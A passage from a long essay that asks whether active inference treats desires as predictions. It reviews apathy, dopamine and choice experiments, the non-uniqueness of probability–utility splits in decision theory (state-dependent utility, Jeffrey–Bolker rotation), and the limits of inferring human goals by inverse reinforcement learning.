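It is less clear that the link supports the strong claim. The game measures where people think a ball went, which is an ordinary belief. A Humean can explain the link by saying that people who care more about hitting the target are more prone to wishful thinking, or that people who expect their actions to succeed have more reason to act. The predictive theory deserves some credit, because it implied that more motivated players would misjudge their results more, while a Humean had no particular reason to expect this.

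Granwald, Triolo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Link Between a Prior Belief for Active Avoidance and Apathy*, show how apathy could depend on beliefs even when values are separate. They asked 521 people to imagine, among other things, carrying home their tips from a bar and meeting a robber. Players could hand over the money, or pay a cost to fight and perhaps keep it. In the model, the value of fighting is

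chance of success × size of the tips − cost of fighting

Suppose the tips are worth 100 points and fighting is worth −40. Someone who expects to win 60% of the time values fighting for the tips at 20 points and will probably fight. Someone who expects to win 30% of the time values it at −10 and will probably give up the tips, despite caring just as much about the money.

People who started out more optimistic about success reported less behavioural apathy, but the correlation was only 0.12. The result also complicates the precision account. Hezemans and his co-authors had suggested that depression might involve a lower average expectation of success, and apathy a less precise one. Granwald and colleagues found that the average expectation was related to apathy and had no direct link to depression.

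If a reward is an outcome that the brain predicts with high precision, paying people to hit the target in the ball game should make that prediction more precise. Instead, the prediction became slightly less precise relative to the spread of the players' actual performance. Hezemans and colleagues suggest that a less precise prediction helps people learn from their mistakes when money is at stake. That is possible, but then the theory could have accommodated either result. The measure is also hard to interpret, because payment made players more consistent, which would have lowered this relative precision even if their predictions had stayed the same.

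Drug trials could show whether precision causes motivation. Hezemans and colleagues gave their 17 patients atomoxetine, which raises levels of the brain chemical noradrenaline. On average, the drug did not change the weight of their predictions, but it tended to raise the weight in patients with more damage to the locus coeruleus, the brain's main source of noradrenaline. The correlation between the drug's effect and the health of this region was −0.59. The researchers did not set out to test whether the drug reduced apathy.

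*GABAergic regulation of action-outcome priors in conditions associated with frontotemporal degeneration* describes a trial of zolpidem, a drug that strengthens inhibition between neurons. It compared 20 healthy people with 23 patients who had one of two degenerative brain diseases. The patients were more apathetic and made less precise predictions, with a Bayes factor of 20 for the difference in precision. On zolpidem the factor fell to 0.86, and the researchers conclude that the drug partially restored precision. But a factor so close to 1 barely favours no difference over a difference, so it is weak evidence that the gap had closed. The trial also analysed only 23 of the 40 patients it recruited.

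Even a drug that reliably raised both precision and motivation would not prove the strong claim, because the drug might make people care more about the target, and caring might then bias their guesses.

### What dopamine signals

According to the best-known theory, dopamine carries a reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys and found that they fired when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead, and they paused if the juice then failed to come. Reinforcement learning uses errors like these to update stored values, as in the example of Ruth and the squid.

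Active inference gives dopamine a different role. The mountain-car simulation treated it as the precision of the agent's expectations about movement. Newer models treat it as the precision of beliefs about policies, or the agent's confidence in its plans. If γ is this confidence, a plan with expected free energy G has a probability proportional to e^(−γ × G) instead of e^(−G). When two plans differ in G by 1, the agent picks the better one, which has the lower G, 73% of the time if γ is 1, 98% if γ is 4, and only 56% if γ is a quarter. An agent with low dopamine would therefore still rank its plans correctly, but the ranking would have little effect on which plan it picks.

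Schultz's monkey experiments don't easily distinguish between these theories. A light that signals juice is good news about reward, and it also gives the monkey more reason to be confident that its plan will work. If the juice doesn't come, that is bad news about both. The theories' formulas are also similar. *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2015) points out that γ plays the same role as a standard setting in reinforcement learning, which controls how consistently an agent chooses the option it values most. But an active inference agent keeps inferring what γ should be.

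The theories predict different effects of changing dopamine. If dopamine drives the learning of values, changing it should alter what an animal learns to prefer. If it only sets confidence, the animal's preferences should stay the same, but the animal should pursue them more or less reliably. This is hard to test because an animal that acts less reliably also gets less experience to learn from.

Evidence from Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, is mixed. According to Hezemans and colleagues, apathetic patients exert less effort for a given reward, and experiments that withdraw their dopamine medication show that dopamine influences this effort. Both theories can explain these findings. But many patients stay apathetic on the medication, and the severity of their apathy has no clear relation to the dose. Any theory that attributes apathy to dopamine alone has trouble explaining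 this.

Two findings fit the value account slightly better. First, *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* describes two studies in which apathetic patients moved towards rewarding targets as vigorously as other patients, although their sensitivity to the reward had changed. A general loss of confidence in action should have weakened their movements too. However, a third study did find weaker movements. Second, *The Correlation Between Apathy and the Efficacy of Rehabilitation* reports that Gilmour and colleagues found reduced activity during value-based decisions in apathetic patients' left ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area many researchers associate with value.

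Even if the confidence theory of dopamine were correct, it would lend little support to the strong claim, because the models that use γ in this way already have a separate C. In these models, γ only determines how closely the agent's choices follow its scores.

### Snacks, colours and apples

Experiments on choice can test the weak claim more directly, because active inference, unlike expected utility theory, adds a bonus for unpredictable outcomes. Schwartenbeck and his colleagues looked for this bonus in the choices of 20 hungry people. In each trial, people chose between two sets of snacks, knowing they would receive one random snack from one of the sets they had chosen. The researchers left out snacks that people strongly liked or disliked, so that many of the choices would be close.

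Suppose one set holds a chocolate bar and the other holds four different snacks, each of which Ruth likes exactly as much as the chocolate. Under expected utility theory, she would choose between the sets at random. The entropy of the outcome is 0 for the chocolate bar and 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) for the four snacks. With γ at 1, an active inference agent would pick the larger set 80% of the time.

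People did lean towards the larger sets. A statistical model with expected utility, risk and entropy outperformed one without entropy, with a 99% probability that it was the more common pattern among people. In the trials where active inference predicted a clear preference but expected utility theory predicted a near coin toss or the opposite choice, people chose as active inference predicted 75% of the time.

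Expected utility still strongly influenced people's choices, although the paper's title contrasts minimising surprise with maximising value. *Cooperation and Social Rules Emerging From the Principle of Surprise Minimization* more accurately describes the theory as an extension of utility maximisation. A Humean can predict the same choices by adding that people like variety or a little suspense.

Another, simpler explanation is that people find a bigger assortment more attractive. The snacks in a set were always equally likely, so the only way to raise the entropy was to add more kinds of snack. A follow-up with 19 people replaced the snacks with coloured squares and found the same preference for larger sets. That makes hunger an unlikely explanation, but four colours are still more interesting to look at than one. A better test would offer two sets of the same four snacks, one in which each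 snack is equally likely and one in which the chocolate bar almost always comes up.

The researchers inferred each person's preferences from their choices alone, and these preferences correlated at 0.90 with how people rated the snacks. They used this result only as a check, but it is the most encouraging one for value learning, because it means a machine that assumed the right kind of C could have learned which snacks people liked without asking them. However, the odds in this setting were clear, and nobody had false beliefs about them.

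Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The neural correlates of novelty and variability in human decision-making*, fitted active inference and reinforcement learning models to data from the same 25 people. Over 120 rounds, the players collected apples in an imaginary forest. One path always gave 6 apples. The other gave 0 to 12, and tended to give more in some rounds and fewer in others. In some rounds, players could give a ranger one apple to find out which kind of round it was.

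Active inference fitted the choices better than either of two reinforcement learning models, even after a penalty for having more adjustable settings (it has five, and the others have two and three). Players asked the ranger very often, which the researchers take as a sign that people value information.

But asking the ranger is also the best way to collect apples. The risky path gives an average of 9.6 apples in generous rounds and 2.4 in stingy ones, so a player who never asks can expect 6 per round on either path. A player who asks can take the risky path in generous rounds and the safe path in the others, for an average of

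0.5 × 9.6 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 6.8

Someone who cared only about apples would therefore ask too, once they knew the odds. A bonus for information matters mainly in the early rounds, when players are still learning what the paths give. Neither reinforcement learning model had such a bonus, though researchers can easily add one. The comparison therefore favours models that value information over models that don't, and either kind can keep values separate from predictions. The brain recordings linked frontal activity to expected free energy, but they are also compatible with separate values, because a reward model with an information bonus would compute a similar score.

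Surprise can also play a role in reinforcement learning, as well as active inference. Sumiya and Katahira (2020), in *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning*, propose a model in which a surprising outcome is worth less to the person who gets it. The model predicts that people will avoid risky options that often surprise them, whereas the people in Schwartenbeck's study sought unpredictable ones. Both could be right about different situations, but the contrast shows how much a model's predictions depend on the details the modeller adds.

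These detailed models can fail to fit behaviour, unlike the broad theory, which critics accuse of fitting any behaviour. In simulations for *Active inference with reusable state-dependent value profiles*, a set of active inference models gave a poor fit to the choices of a simple reinforcement learning program.

### Wanting what one has only disliked

Habit could explain why people with addictions crave drugs they don't expect to enjoy. A 2013 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge avoids this problem.

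Researchers taught rats that whenever a certain lever appeared, a squirt of extremely salty water would follow. The rats hated the water and kept away from the lever. The researchers then gave them injections that made their bodies crave sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and nibbled it, before they had tasted the salt again.

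The lever signalled salt before and after the injection, so nothing had changed what the rats expected from it, yet they went from avoiding it to seeking it. A Humean would say their belief stayed the same while their desire changed. In an active inference model with a separate C, the need for sodium could raise the preference for salt without changing the rest of the model.

Some theories with separate values also fail here. A simple reinforcement learning agent that had stored a bad value for the lever would keep avoiding it until it had tasted the salt again and found it good. The frozen-lake agent, which learned its preferences by counting, would do even worse. After so many squirts of salt, it would already prefer salt before the injection.

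A defender of the strong claim can say that rats are born with a fixed prediction that they will taste salt whenever they are short of sodium, and evolution could well have supplied one. But the rat's brain would then contain both a learned prediction that the lever brings salt, which was the same on both days, and an innate one that drove the rat to the lever only when it needed sodium. The first would act as a belief and the second as a desire. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that brains keep the two roles separate, though it doesn't show whether brains encode both as predictions.

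### Demski's false-feedback test

A more direct test would look for behaviour that makes sense only if animals act to confirm their predictions. Possible examples came up in a discussion of *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, an essay on the problems that predictive minds pose for value learning. The essay's author suggested that people should be biased towards actions that prove their models right, even when this harms them. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, answered that social creatures have another reason to do this, since they benefit from looking right in front of others. He therefore proposed testing animals that don't live in groups.

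In Demski's test, an animal works towards a goal while false feedback makes it think it is doing worse than it is. The experimenter then suddenly corrects the feedback. An animal that only wants the goal should carry on from where it really is, but one that acts to remove prediction errors might first go back to where it believed it was.

Suppose a cat gets more food the higher it raises its paw. Its paw is at 10 centimetres, but the feedback indicates 6. When the feedback changes to 10, does the cat lower its paw to 6 before trying to raise it again?

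Demski points out that a cat might lower its paw because it has just learned that it was doing better than it thought, so more effort may no longer be worthwhile. Varying the false reading could help to separate this explanation from the idea that the cat is restoring its prediction. A cat that is weighing food against effort should settle at about the same height whether the earlier feedback indicated 4, 6 or 8 centimetres, because the true costs and benefits are the same each time, while a cat that is restoring its prediction should go to the height indicated.

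In another version, the animal pushes an object across the floor to a target and gets false feedback about where the object is. After the correction, it might push the object back to where it had thought the object was. Demski worries that the animal may have learned a route from that place and trust it more than a new one, which can be sensible if the animal is unsure of the alternatives. An experimenter could reduce this problem by first training the animal from starting points all over the floor, until no route was much more familiar than another.

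A Humean would have trouble explaining why animals still went back after these precautions. If they didn't go back, that would count against only some versions of the predictive theory. A defender could say that the prediction that resists change is about reaching the target, while the animal's estimate of its present position is an ordinary belief, which should change as soon as the feedback does. Demski notes that some versions of active inference reproduce expected utility maximisation exactly, and no experiment on choices could distinguish those versions from a theory with separate beliefs and desires.

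## Is the split between belief and utility unique in ordinary decision theory?

In ordinary decision theory, many different pairs of probabilities and utilities lead to the same choices. The theory gives each person one set of probabilities and a separate set of utilities, so it seems to draw the line between belief and desire that the predictive theory blurs. But someone who watches Ruth can work out only which pairs fit her behaviour, and can't tell from her choices alone which pair is hers. Economists knew about this problem decades before anyone proposed that desires are predictions.

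### Likely rain or important rain

In Ruth's original umbrella problem, the chance of rain is 0.6 and each outcome has the same utility whatever the weather. We can divide the probability of rain by three and multiply every utility in the rain by three, then double the probability of dry weather and halve every utility in it.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility | Rain (0.2) | No rain (0.8) | Expected utility |
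|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The expected utilities are the same because each one is a sum of probabilities times utilities, and the factors cancel. This works for every option Ruth could face, including bets on the weather. So she may think rain is likely, or think it is unlikely but care six times as much about what happens to her in the rain as in dry weather.

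Economists call utilities state-dependent when the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. Health insurance is an ordinary example. Someone who buys generous coverage may expect to fall ill, or may just expect to have more use for money if she does.

*The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) shows that the same preferences can be represented with any probabilities, as long as every possible state has a probability above zero and the utilities are adjusted to match. An example comes from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990). Suppose Ruth is indifferent between winning £100 if the government wins an election and winning £100 if it loses. A pound will be worth one dollar if the government wins, but only half a dollar if it loses. An observer who assumes that a pound is worth the same to Ruth either way will conclude that she thinks the government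 has a 1/2 chance of winning.

Another observer offers her bets in dollars. She is indifferent between $200 if the government wins and $100 if it loses, since each is worth £200 when she gets it. If this observer assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to her, the observer will conclude that she gives the government a 1/3 chance of winning. The two observers reach different answers because each assumes that a different currency has a constant value to her.

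In finance, the prices an investor will pay don't separate her beliefs from her utilities. Suppose she thinks a recession has a 20% chance, and a pound would be worth twice as much to her in a recession. Multiplying each state's probability by the relative value of a pound gives weights of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for a recession and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for no recession, which become 1/3 and 2/3 when scaled to add up to one. Ignoring interest, she will pay the same prices as someone who doesn't mind risk and thinks a recession has a one in three chance. Traders call these adjusted figures risk-neutral probabilities and use them to price derivatives. Reading the 1/3 as her forecast would overstate how likely she thinks a recession is, because it also reflects her greater need for money in one.

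Evidence doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose Ruth hears a forecast of dry weather, and such forecasts are four times as common before dry days as before wet ones. Under the first description, her probability of rain falls from 0.6 to about 0.27, and leaving the umbrella scores 7.3 against 5 for taking it. Under the second, her probability falls from 0.2 to about 0.06, and leaving the umbrella scores 4.7 against 3.2. She switches from taking the umbrella to leaving it under both descriptions, because the forecast divides the odds of rain by four whatever they were before.

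An observer could look up how often it rains on days like this and choose the description that matches, but that assumes Ruth's beliefs are accurate. People's beliefs are often inaccurate, which is the main reason to separate beliefs from desires.

The ambiguity can disappear if a person has some influence over which state comes about. Suppose Ruth's cellar has a 0.6 chance of flooding if she does nothing and a 0.2 chance if she clears the drains, which costs her no effort. If an observer multiplies her flood probabilities by r and her no-flood probabilities by t, they must still add up to one in both cases:

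0.6r + 0.4t = 1

0.2r + 0.8t = 1

The only solution is r = t = 1, so the observer can't change the probabilities at all. This assumes that how much things matter to Ruth may depend on the flood but not on what she did about it, which Baccelli acknowledges is also a substantial assumption. Under the same assumption, choices can sometimes identify the beliefs of cautious people who judge each option by the least favourable of several probability estimates. Choices alone can't identify the beliefs of an ordinary expected utility maximiser who has no influence over the weather.

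### What the complete class theorem allows

Defenders of active inference often cite the complete class theorem when they replace utilities with beliefs, but the theorem supports less than these citations suggest. *What is value*, a 2012 paper that Friston co-wrote, replaces cost functions (utilities with the sign reversed) with prior beliefs and says this replacement is related to the theorem. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* uses the theorem to argue that a whole class of neural networks implicitly performs active inference.

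Demski's *Complete Class* explains it with an example much like this one. An agent can choose among three actions without knowing which of two worlds it is in:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | 1 | 10 |
| Action B | 10 | 1 |
| Action C | 2 | 2 |

There is never a good reason to choose C, even though it beats A in World 1 and B in World 2, because tossing a coin between A and B gives an average of 5.5 in both worlds. An action is admissible if no alternative, including a random mixture, does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. The theorem is that, with finitely many worlds and actions, every admissible action has the highest expected utility under some probabilities for the worlds.

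With infinitely many actions, some of those probabilities may have to be zero. A commenter on Demski's post gives the example of a forecaster who can announce any chance of heads from 0% to 100% and is penalized by the square of the error. If the coin lands tails, announcing 0% does better than any other announcement, so always announcing 0% is admissible. But it is optimal only for someone who is certain of tails. *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2019) proves a much more general result, that every admissible rule is optimal under some prior as long as losses can't fall without limit. The proof uses a broader definition of probability than the usual one.

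In the theorem, the utilities are fixed and only the probabilities can vary. Clark therefore overstated the result when he cited Brown's 1981 proof for the claim that any behaviour is optimal under some priors. Choosing C isn't optimal under any prior unless we change the utilities in the table. If we may change those too, we can make any behaviour look optimal without the theorem, by giving a high utility to whatever the agent did.

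The theorem also doesn't show that probabilities can replace utilities entirely. Suppose Ruth doesn't mind getting wet, so that having her hands free is worth 10 in any weather and carrying an umbrella is worth 5. She should then leave the umbrella at home whatever the chance of rain, so no belief about the weather can replace a desire to stay dry.

*What is value* avoids this problem by using a different kind of prior, one about how the world will change from one state to the next. Ruth's prior might assign high probability to people like her staying dry even when it rains. This is the optimistic prior again, and the theorem gives no reason to think it is a belief about the weather or anything else. The paper also acknowledges that the pair of prior and cost function "is not necessarily unique".

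Even the probabilities that the theorem does provide need not be beliefs. *Complete Class* points out that the proof also works if the columns are people instead of possible worlds. The numbers then represent how good each policy is for each person, and the "prior" is how much weight each person gets. A council that gives pensioners twice the weight of other residents doesn't believe pensioners are twice as probable. In the same way, a high weight on a rainy world may mean that Ruth expects rain or that she cares more about what happens if it rains.

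### Rotating beliefs into values

Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a decision theory in which everything a person can consider, including her own actions, has both a probability and a value. In this theory, probability and value can mix in a different way, called Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. Vladimir Nesov described the idea in *Bayesian utility* (2009), and Demski later presented it in a geometric form that he credits to Scott Garrabrant.

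Draw each event as an arrow that starts at zero. Its horizontal part is the event's probability, P, and its vertical part is Q, the probability times the value V:

Q = P × V

The value is then Q ÷ P, the slope of the arrow, so the person prefers events with steeper arrows. If two events can't both happen, the arrow for "one or the other" is the sum of their arrows.

Now rotate every arrow by the same angle θ:

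new P = P × cos θ − Q × sin θ

new Q = P × sin θ + Q × cos θ

If every arrow still points to the right after the rotation, the steepest arrow is still the steepest, so the person's preferences stay the same even though the probabilities and values have changed.

In Demski's example, a traveller must take a left or a right path without knowing which of two equally likely worlds she is in. In Left World, the left path leads to a city worth 1 and the right path to badlands worth −1. In Right World, the left path leads to a swamp worth −0.5 and the right path to a village worth 0.5. She is initially equally likely to take either path. The table shows the effect of rotating her arrows by 30 degrees and then rescaling the new probabilities to add up to one.

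| | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, golden city | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
| Left path, swamp | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Right path, badlands | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right path, village | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| Left path overall | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Right path overall | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.57 | 0.29 |

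She goes left in both descriptions. Before the rotation, the chance that she is in Left World is 0.5 whichever path she takes. After it, the chance is about 0.25 if she goes left and 0.69 if she goes right, so her choice of path is now evidence about which world she is in. The difference in value between the two paths also grows, from 2 to 4 in Left World and from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World. The rotated traveller is more pessimistic about where each path leads, but she also values the golden city much more, and the two changes cancel out.

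The two descriptions also lead to the same choice after she gets new evidence. If a sign tells her that she is in Right World, the village beats the swamp by 0.5 to −0.5 in the original description and by 1.51 to 0.06 in the rotated one, so she goes right in both. *Bayesian utility* gives the general reason, which is that P and Q update by the same rule. Learning something removes the arrows for whatever it rules out, and the remaining arrows end up the same whether we rotate them before or after.

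No probability can be negative, so the angle of rotation in this example must be less than 45 degrees in either direction. At 45 degrees one way the golden city would have a probability of zero, and at 45 degrees the other way the badlands would. Bolker's *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision* describes when any rotation is possible. In terms of values, there must be a limit either to how good things can get or to how bad they can get. Without either limit, even the smallest rotation would make some probability negative, so only the original probabilities fit.

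Rotation also changes an event's probability by an amount that depends only on its value. If Ruth doesn't care how a coin lands, heads and tails have the same value and the coin stays fair. The two worlds in the example have the same average value, so the overall chance of Left World is still 0.5 after the rotation. State-dependent utilities allow far more freedom, since an observer can pair them with almost any probabilities.

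Preferences in this theory also carry some information about beliefs. Suppose Ruth would rather hear that she has won a holiday than that she has won a book, but would rather hear "you have won a book or nothing" than "you have won a holiday or nothing". This makes sense if she thinks the holiday is very unlikely, because the second message then almost certainly means she has won nothing. *Bayesian utility* proves that no choice of values could produce these preferences if she thought all three results equally likely.

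### What Savage assumes

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which most economists use, seems to avoid this problem. If a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities, combined with a utility function, fits them.

In Savage's theory, states of the world have probabilities but actions don't, and the probability of a state is the same whatever the person does. This excludes the rotated traveller, who thinks Left World is more likely if she goes right. Savage also requires her to rank every way of assigning outcomes to states. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* objects that this includes absurd options, such as one that brings a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. Jeffrey and Bolker ask people to rank only what they consider possible, but these rankings usually don't determine unique probabilities.

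Demski considers it cheating to rule out the rotation by axiom. That seems too harsh, because a traveller who knows that her choice of path is unconnected to which world she is in has an excellent reason to reject the rotated description. But this reason comes from her understanding of how the world works, and we can't infer that understanding from her preferences alone.

State-dependent utilities are harder to exclude. One of Savage's axioms, P4, says that the event a person would rather bet on shouldn't depend on the prize. Someone who would rather bet on rain when the prize is an umbrella, but on dry weather when the prize is sunglasses, violates P4. *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999) shows that dropping P4 produces a theory with state-dependent utilities. But keeping P4 doesn't exclude them. If everything matters to Ruth three times as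 much when it rains, the event she would rather bet on still won't depend on the prize.

Savage's probabilities are unique only if we also assume that utilities don't depend on the state. Baccelli quotes the economist Edi Karni, who calls this assumption a "convention" that the axioms don't imply. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that many sets of probabilities may fit the same preferences and offer an economic argument for picking one.

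So choices alone don't determine a unique split, and we get one only by stipulation. There may still be a fact about what Ruth believes. *Realism and representations in decision theory* argues that two descriptions can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. If Ruth says that rain is unlikely but that getting soaked would ruin her week, that is decent evidence for the second description, though many economists have wanted to infer beliefs from choices alone.

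### Does the predictive brain add a new problem?

Jan Kulveit argues in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* that if brains work by active inference, "it is hardly possible to disentangle" beliefs from motivations. On this view, motivations affect behaviour only through layers of predictive models, which are full of beliefs. Kulveit imagines someone whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering and who acts in ways that bring them about.

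Demski agreed that it is hard to infer what an agent values but did not think the predictive version of the problem was new, because Jeffrey–Bolker rotation already shows a similar problem in standard decision theory. Kulveit replied that rotation allows a much more limited set of transformations and leaves the structure of decisions intact.

Demski is right that the split was never unique, and this can matter even for people with ordinary beliefs and desires. Suppose two pairs of beliefs and utilities both fit everything Ruth has ever done, and a machine has learned one of them. The machine's own forecast gives a 0.4 chance of rain. If it combines that forecast with the utilities from the first pair, leaving the umbrella scores 6 and taking it scores 5. With the utilities from the second pair, leaving it scores 3 and taking it scores 7.5. The machine's advice therefore depends on which pair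 it learned. If it instead gives Ruth evidence and lets her choose, both pairs lead to the same choice.

Kulveit is right that the predictive problem would be different. Rotation never changes the order of a person's preferences, so it can't turn someone who avoids failure into someone who seeks it. The rotated traveller thinks she is more likely to end up in the badlands than the original one does, but that doesn't make her go there. Kulveit's pessimist does act on his expectation in something like this way, and describing the same choices with different probabilities can't explain that.

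But this difference exists only if predictions drive people in this way, and they don't in the versions of active inference that just reproduce expected utility maximisation. Demski thinks that if we don't know which version is correct, the difficulty of finding goals in the theory is more a reason to doubt the theory than evidence that human values are hard to find. Kulveit gave only 60% credence to active inference being a basic design of the brain, and 10% to Friston's account of goals being complete.

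Kulveit proposes that evolution built goal-directed parts into the predictive machinery, each pursuing something like its own utility function. If so, the brain contains goals separate from its forecasts. These goals would be hard to learn because they concern abstract variables deep inside the person's model and compete with one another. Such a theory could keep the distinction between beliefs and desires and still imply that a person's overall goals are very hard to recover.

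## Can goals be inferred from behaviour if they are priors?

Most researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning assume they know what a person expects from each action, then work out which rewards would explain the person's behaviour. This assumption is risky if the person is wrong about the world, and riskier if some of their predictions don't respond to evidence.

Suppose Joan has just started a new job. When she gets stuck, she asks a colleague for help 12% of the time and otherwise struggles on alone. She might dislike help or expect her colleagues to refuse.

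### From choices to rewards

Economists and computer scientists arrived at nearly the same method separately, as Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain. It usually has four steps:

1. The researcher assumes a world model, which gives the probability of each result of each action. Suppose Joan's colleagues say yes 80% of the time. The researcher assumes that Joan knows this.
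2. The researcher assumes a rule that turns values into choices. The most common rule makes the probability of an action proportional to e raised to the power of its value, so people usually pick the better option but not always.
3. For any candidate reward function, the world model and the rule together give the probability of everything the person did. This probability is the likelihood.
4. A computer searches for the reward function with the highest likelihood.

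Let struggling on alone have a value of 0, and suppose the researcher knows that a refusal costs Joan 5. The value of asking is then

0.8 × (worth of help) − 0.2 × 5

Under the rule in step 2, this value equals the logarithm of the odds that Joan asks. Odds of 12 to 88 have a logarithm of about −2, so help must be worth −1.25 to her. If she had 100 chances to ask and took 12, her choices are about 760 times as probable if help is worth −1.25 as if it is worth 0. Using this method, we would infer that Joan mildly dislikes help.

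When actions have long-term consequences, the value of an action also includes the discounted value of the situations it leads to. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Assuming a world model probably does little harm there, because drivers know roughly where the roads go.

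A Bayesian version starts with a prior probability for each possible reward function and multiplies it by the likelihood of the observed behaviour. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, reports that most of the other algorithms amount to finding the most probable reward function under some prior. Stating the prior makes the assumptions about rewards explicit, but the world model is still an input.

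Training language models on human preferences relies on the same assumptions. People see two AI answers and pick the better one. A reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores to make the picks as probable as possible under the rule from step 2. The assumed world model is easy to overlook here. The method treats each pick as a judgment of the answer itself, but people can only judge what they believe about the answer. If most of them wrongly think that a piece of code works, it gets a high score.

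### What stays open when the beliefs are known

Even if the researcher is right about Joan's beliefs and how she chooses, her behaviour may not determine a unique reward function. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the simplest example. If people always choose a best option, a reward of zero for everything explains any behaviour, because every option is equally good. The rule in step 2 excludes this explanation for Joan, because under that rule zero reward would mean she asks half the time.

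A subtler ambiguity remains even with that rule. Suppose all of Ruth's walks start and end at home. If we add 3 to her reward whenever she walks in through the park gate and subtract 3 whenever she walks out, the total for every walk stays the same, so she makes the same choices. An observer can't tell whether she enjoys going into the park and dislikes leaving it, or doesn't care about either.

Mathematicians call this change potential shaping. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that no amount of data on a person's behaviour in one environment can remove the ambiguity. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general environments and adds that behaviour also doesn't determine the rewards for things the person never does. According to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whatever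 values we assign to the situations a person might be in, exactly one reward function fits both those values and the behaviour.

The ambiguity does no harm until the environment changes. Suppose someone locks the park gate, so Ruth can't get in by pushing it. A machine that had learned to assign a value of 3 to her going up to the gate and pushing it would predict that she will keep pushing all day.

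### Dislike or pessimism

Joan's case gets much harder once the researcher stops assuming that she knows the real odds. If she thinks there is only a 20% chance that a colleague will help, the value of asking is

0.2 × (worth of help) − 0.8 × 5

This equals −2 if help is worth 10 to her. So the same behaviour fits a woman who would rather not have help and one who would be delighted to get it.

This problem is so common because there are more unknowns than behaviour can pin down. If someone faces ten situations with two options in each, an observer can measure ten choice probabilities. But it takes up to 20 numbers to describe her rewards, and another 180 to describe her beliefs about which situation each action will lead to. Rawat and Rust conclude that behaviour alone can't determine all of these numbers, and that researchers have to add restrictions.

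Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result: for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. A planner is whatever turns a person's rewards into behaviour, including the person's biases, limited foresight and false beliefs. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore the rewards and just produce the behaviour.

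One of these planners reverses the sign of Joan's rewards. If help is worth −10 to her, a refusal is worth 5, and she thinks help is 20% likely, then asking is worth 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 5 = 2. If she also tends to choose the worse option as strongly as other people tend to choose the better one, she will ask 12% of the time.

This explanation sounds absurd, and scientists often reject absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that simplicity doesn't help. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If the shortest program that reproduces Joan's behaviour has 10,000 characters, no explanation of her behaviour can be much shorter, because you can turn any planner and reward function that explain it into a program that reproduces it by adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward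 function. But a planner that just prints her behaviour, paired with a reward of zero for everything, is hardly any longer than 10,000 characters. The upside-down explanation is also only slightly longer than the sensible one, because it just adds a couple of minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is probably longer than the empty one, because it has to specify exactly how biased a person is. For example, irrelevant numbers can affect how much people will pay, and they seem to affect offers for chocolate more than offers for wine. The minus signs are the bigger problem, because they would make a preference for simplicity fail even if the conjecture were false. A machine that can't rule out any reward function also has no safe plan, because whatever it does, under some reward function it falls short by at least half as much as the worst possible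 plan could.

The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest. It also covers only behaviour, so evidence about how brains make decisions might still help. People do manage to work out what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from observation alone.

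Active inference could supply one such assumption. Wilson and colleagues describe computational phenotyping, in which psychiatric researchers build a model that reproduces the symptoms of a disorder and look for the parameters that produce them. They say an active inference agent always minimises expected free energy, so any odd behaviour must come from mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in its model. This would rule out the possibility that Joan prefers worse options, but it wouldn't determine whether she dislikes help or expects a refusal.

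### Showing her the proof

Showing Joan conclusive records that her colleagues help 80% of the time would separate these two explanations. If she already knew this and dislikes help, she will go on asking 12% of the time. If she had expected a refusal and help is worth 10 to her, the value of asking rises to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, and she will ask 99.9% of the time. By contrast, no evidence could separate the two descriptions in a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation.

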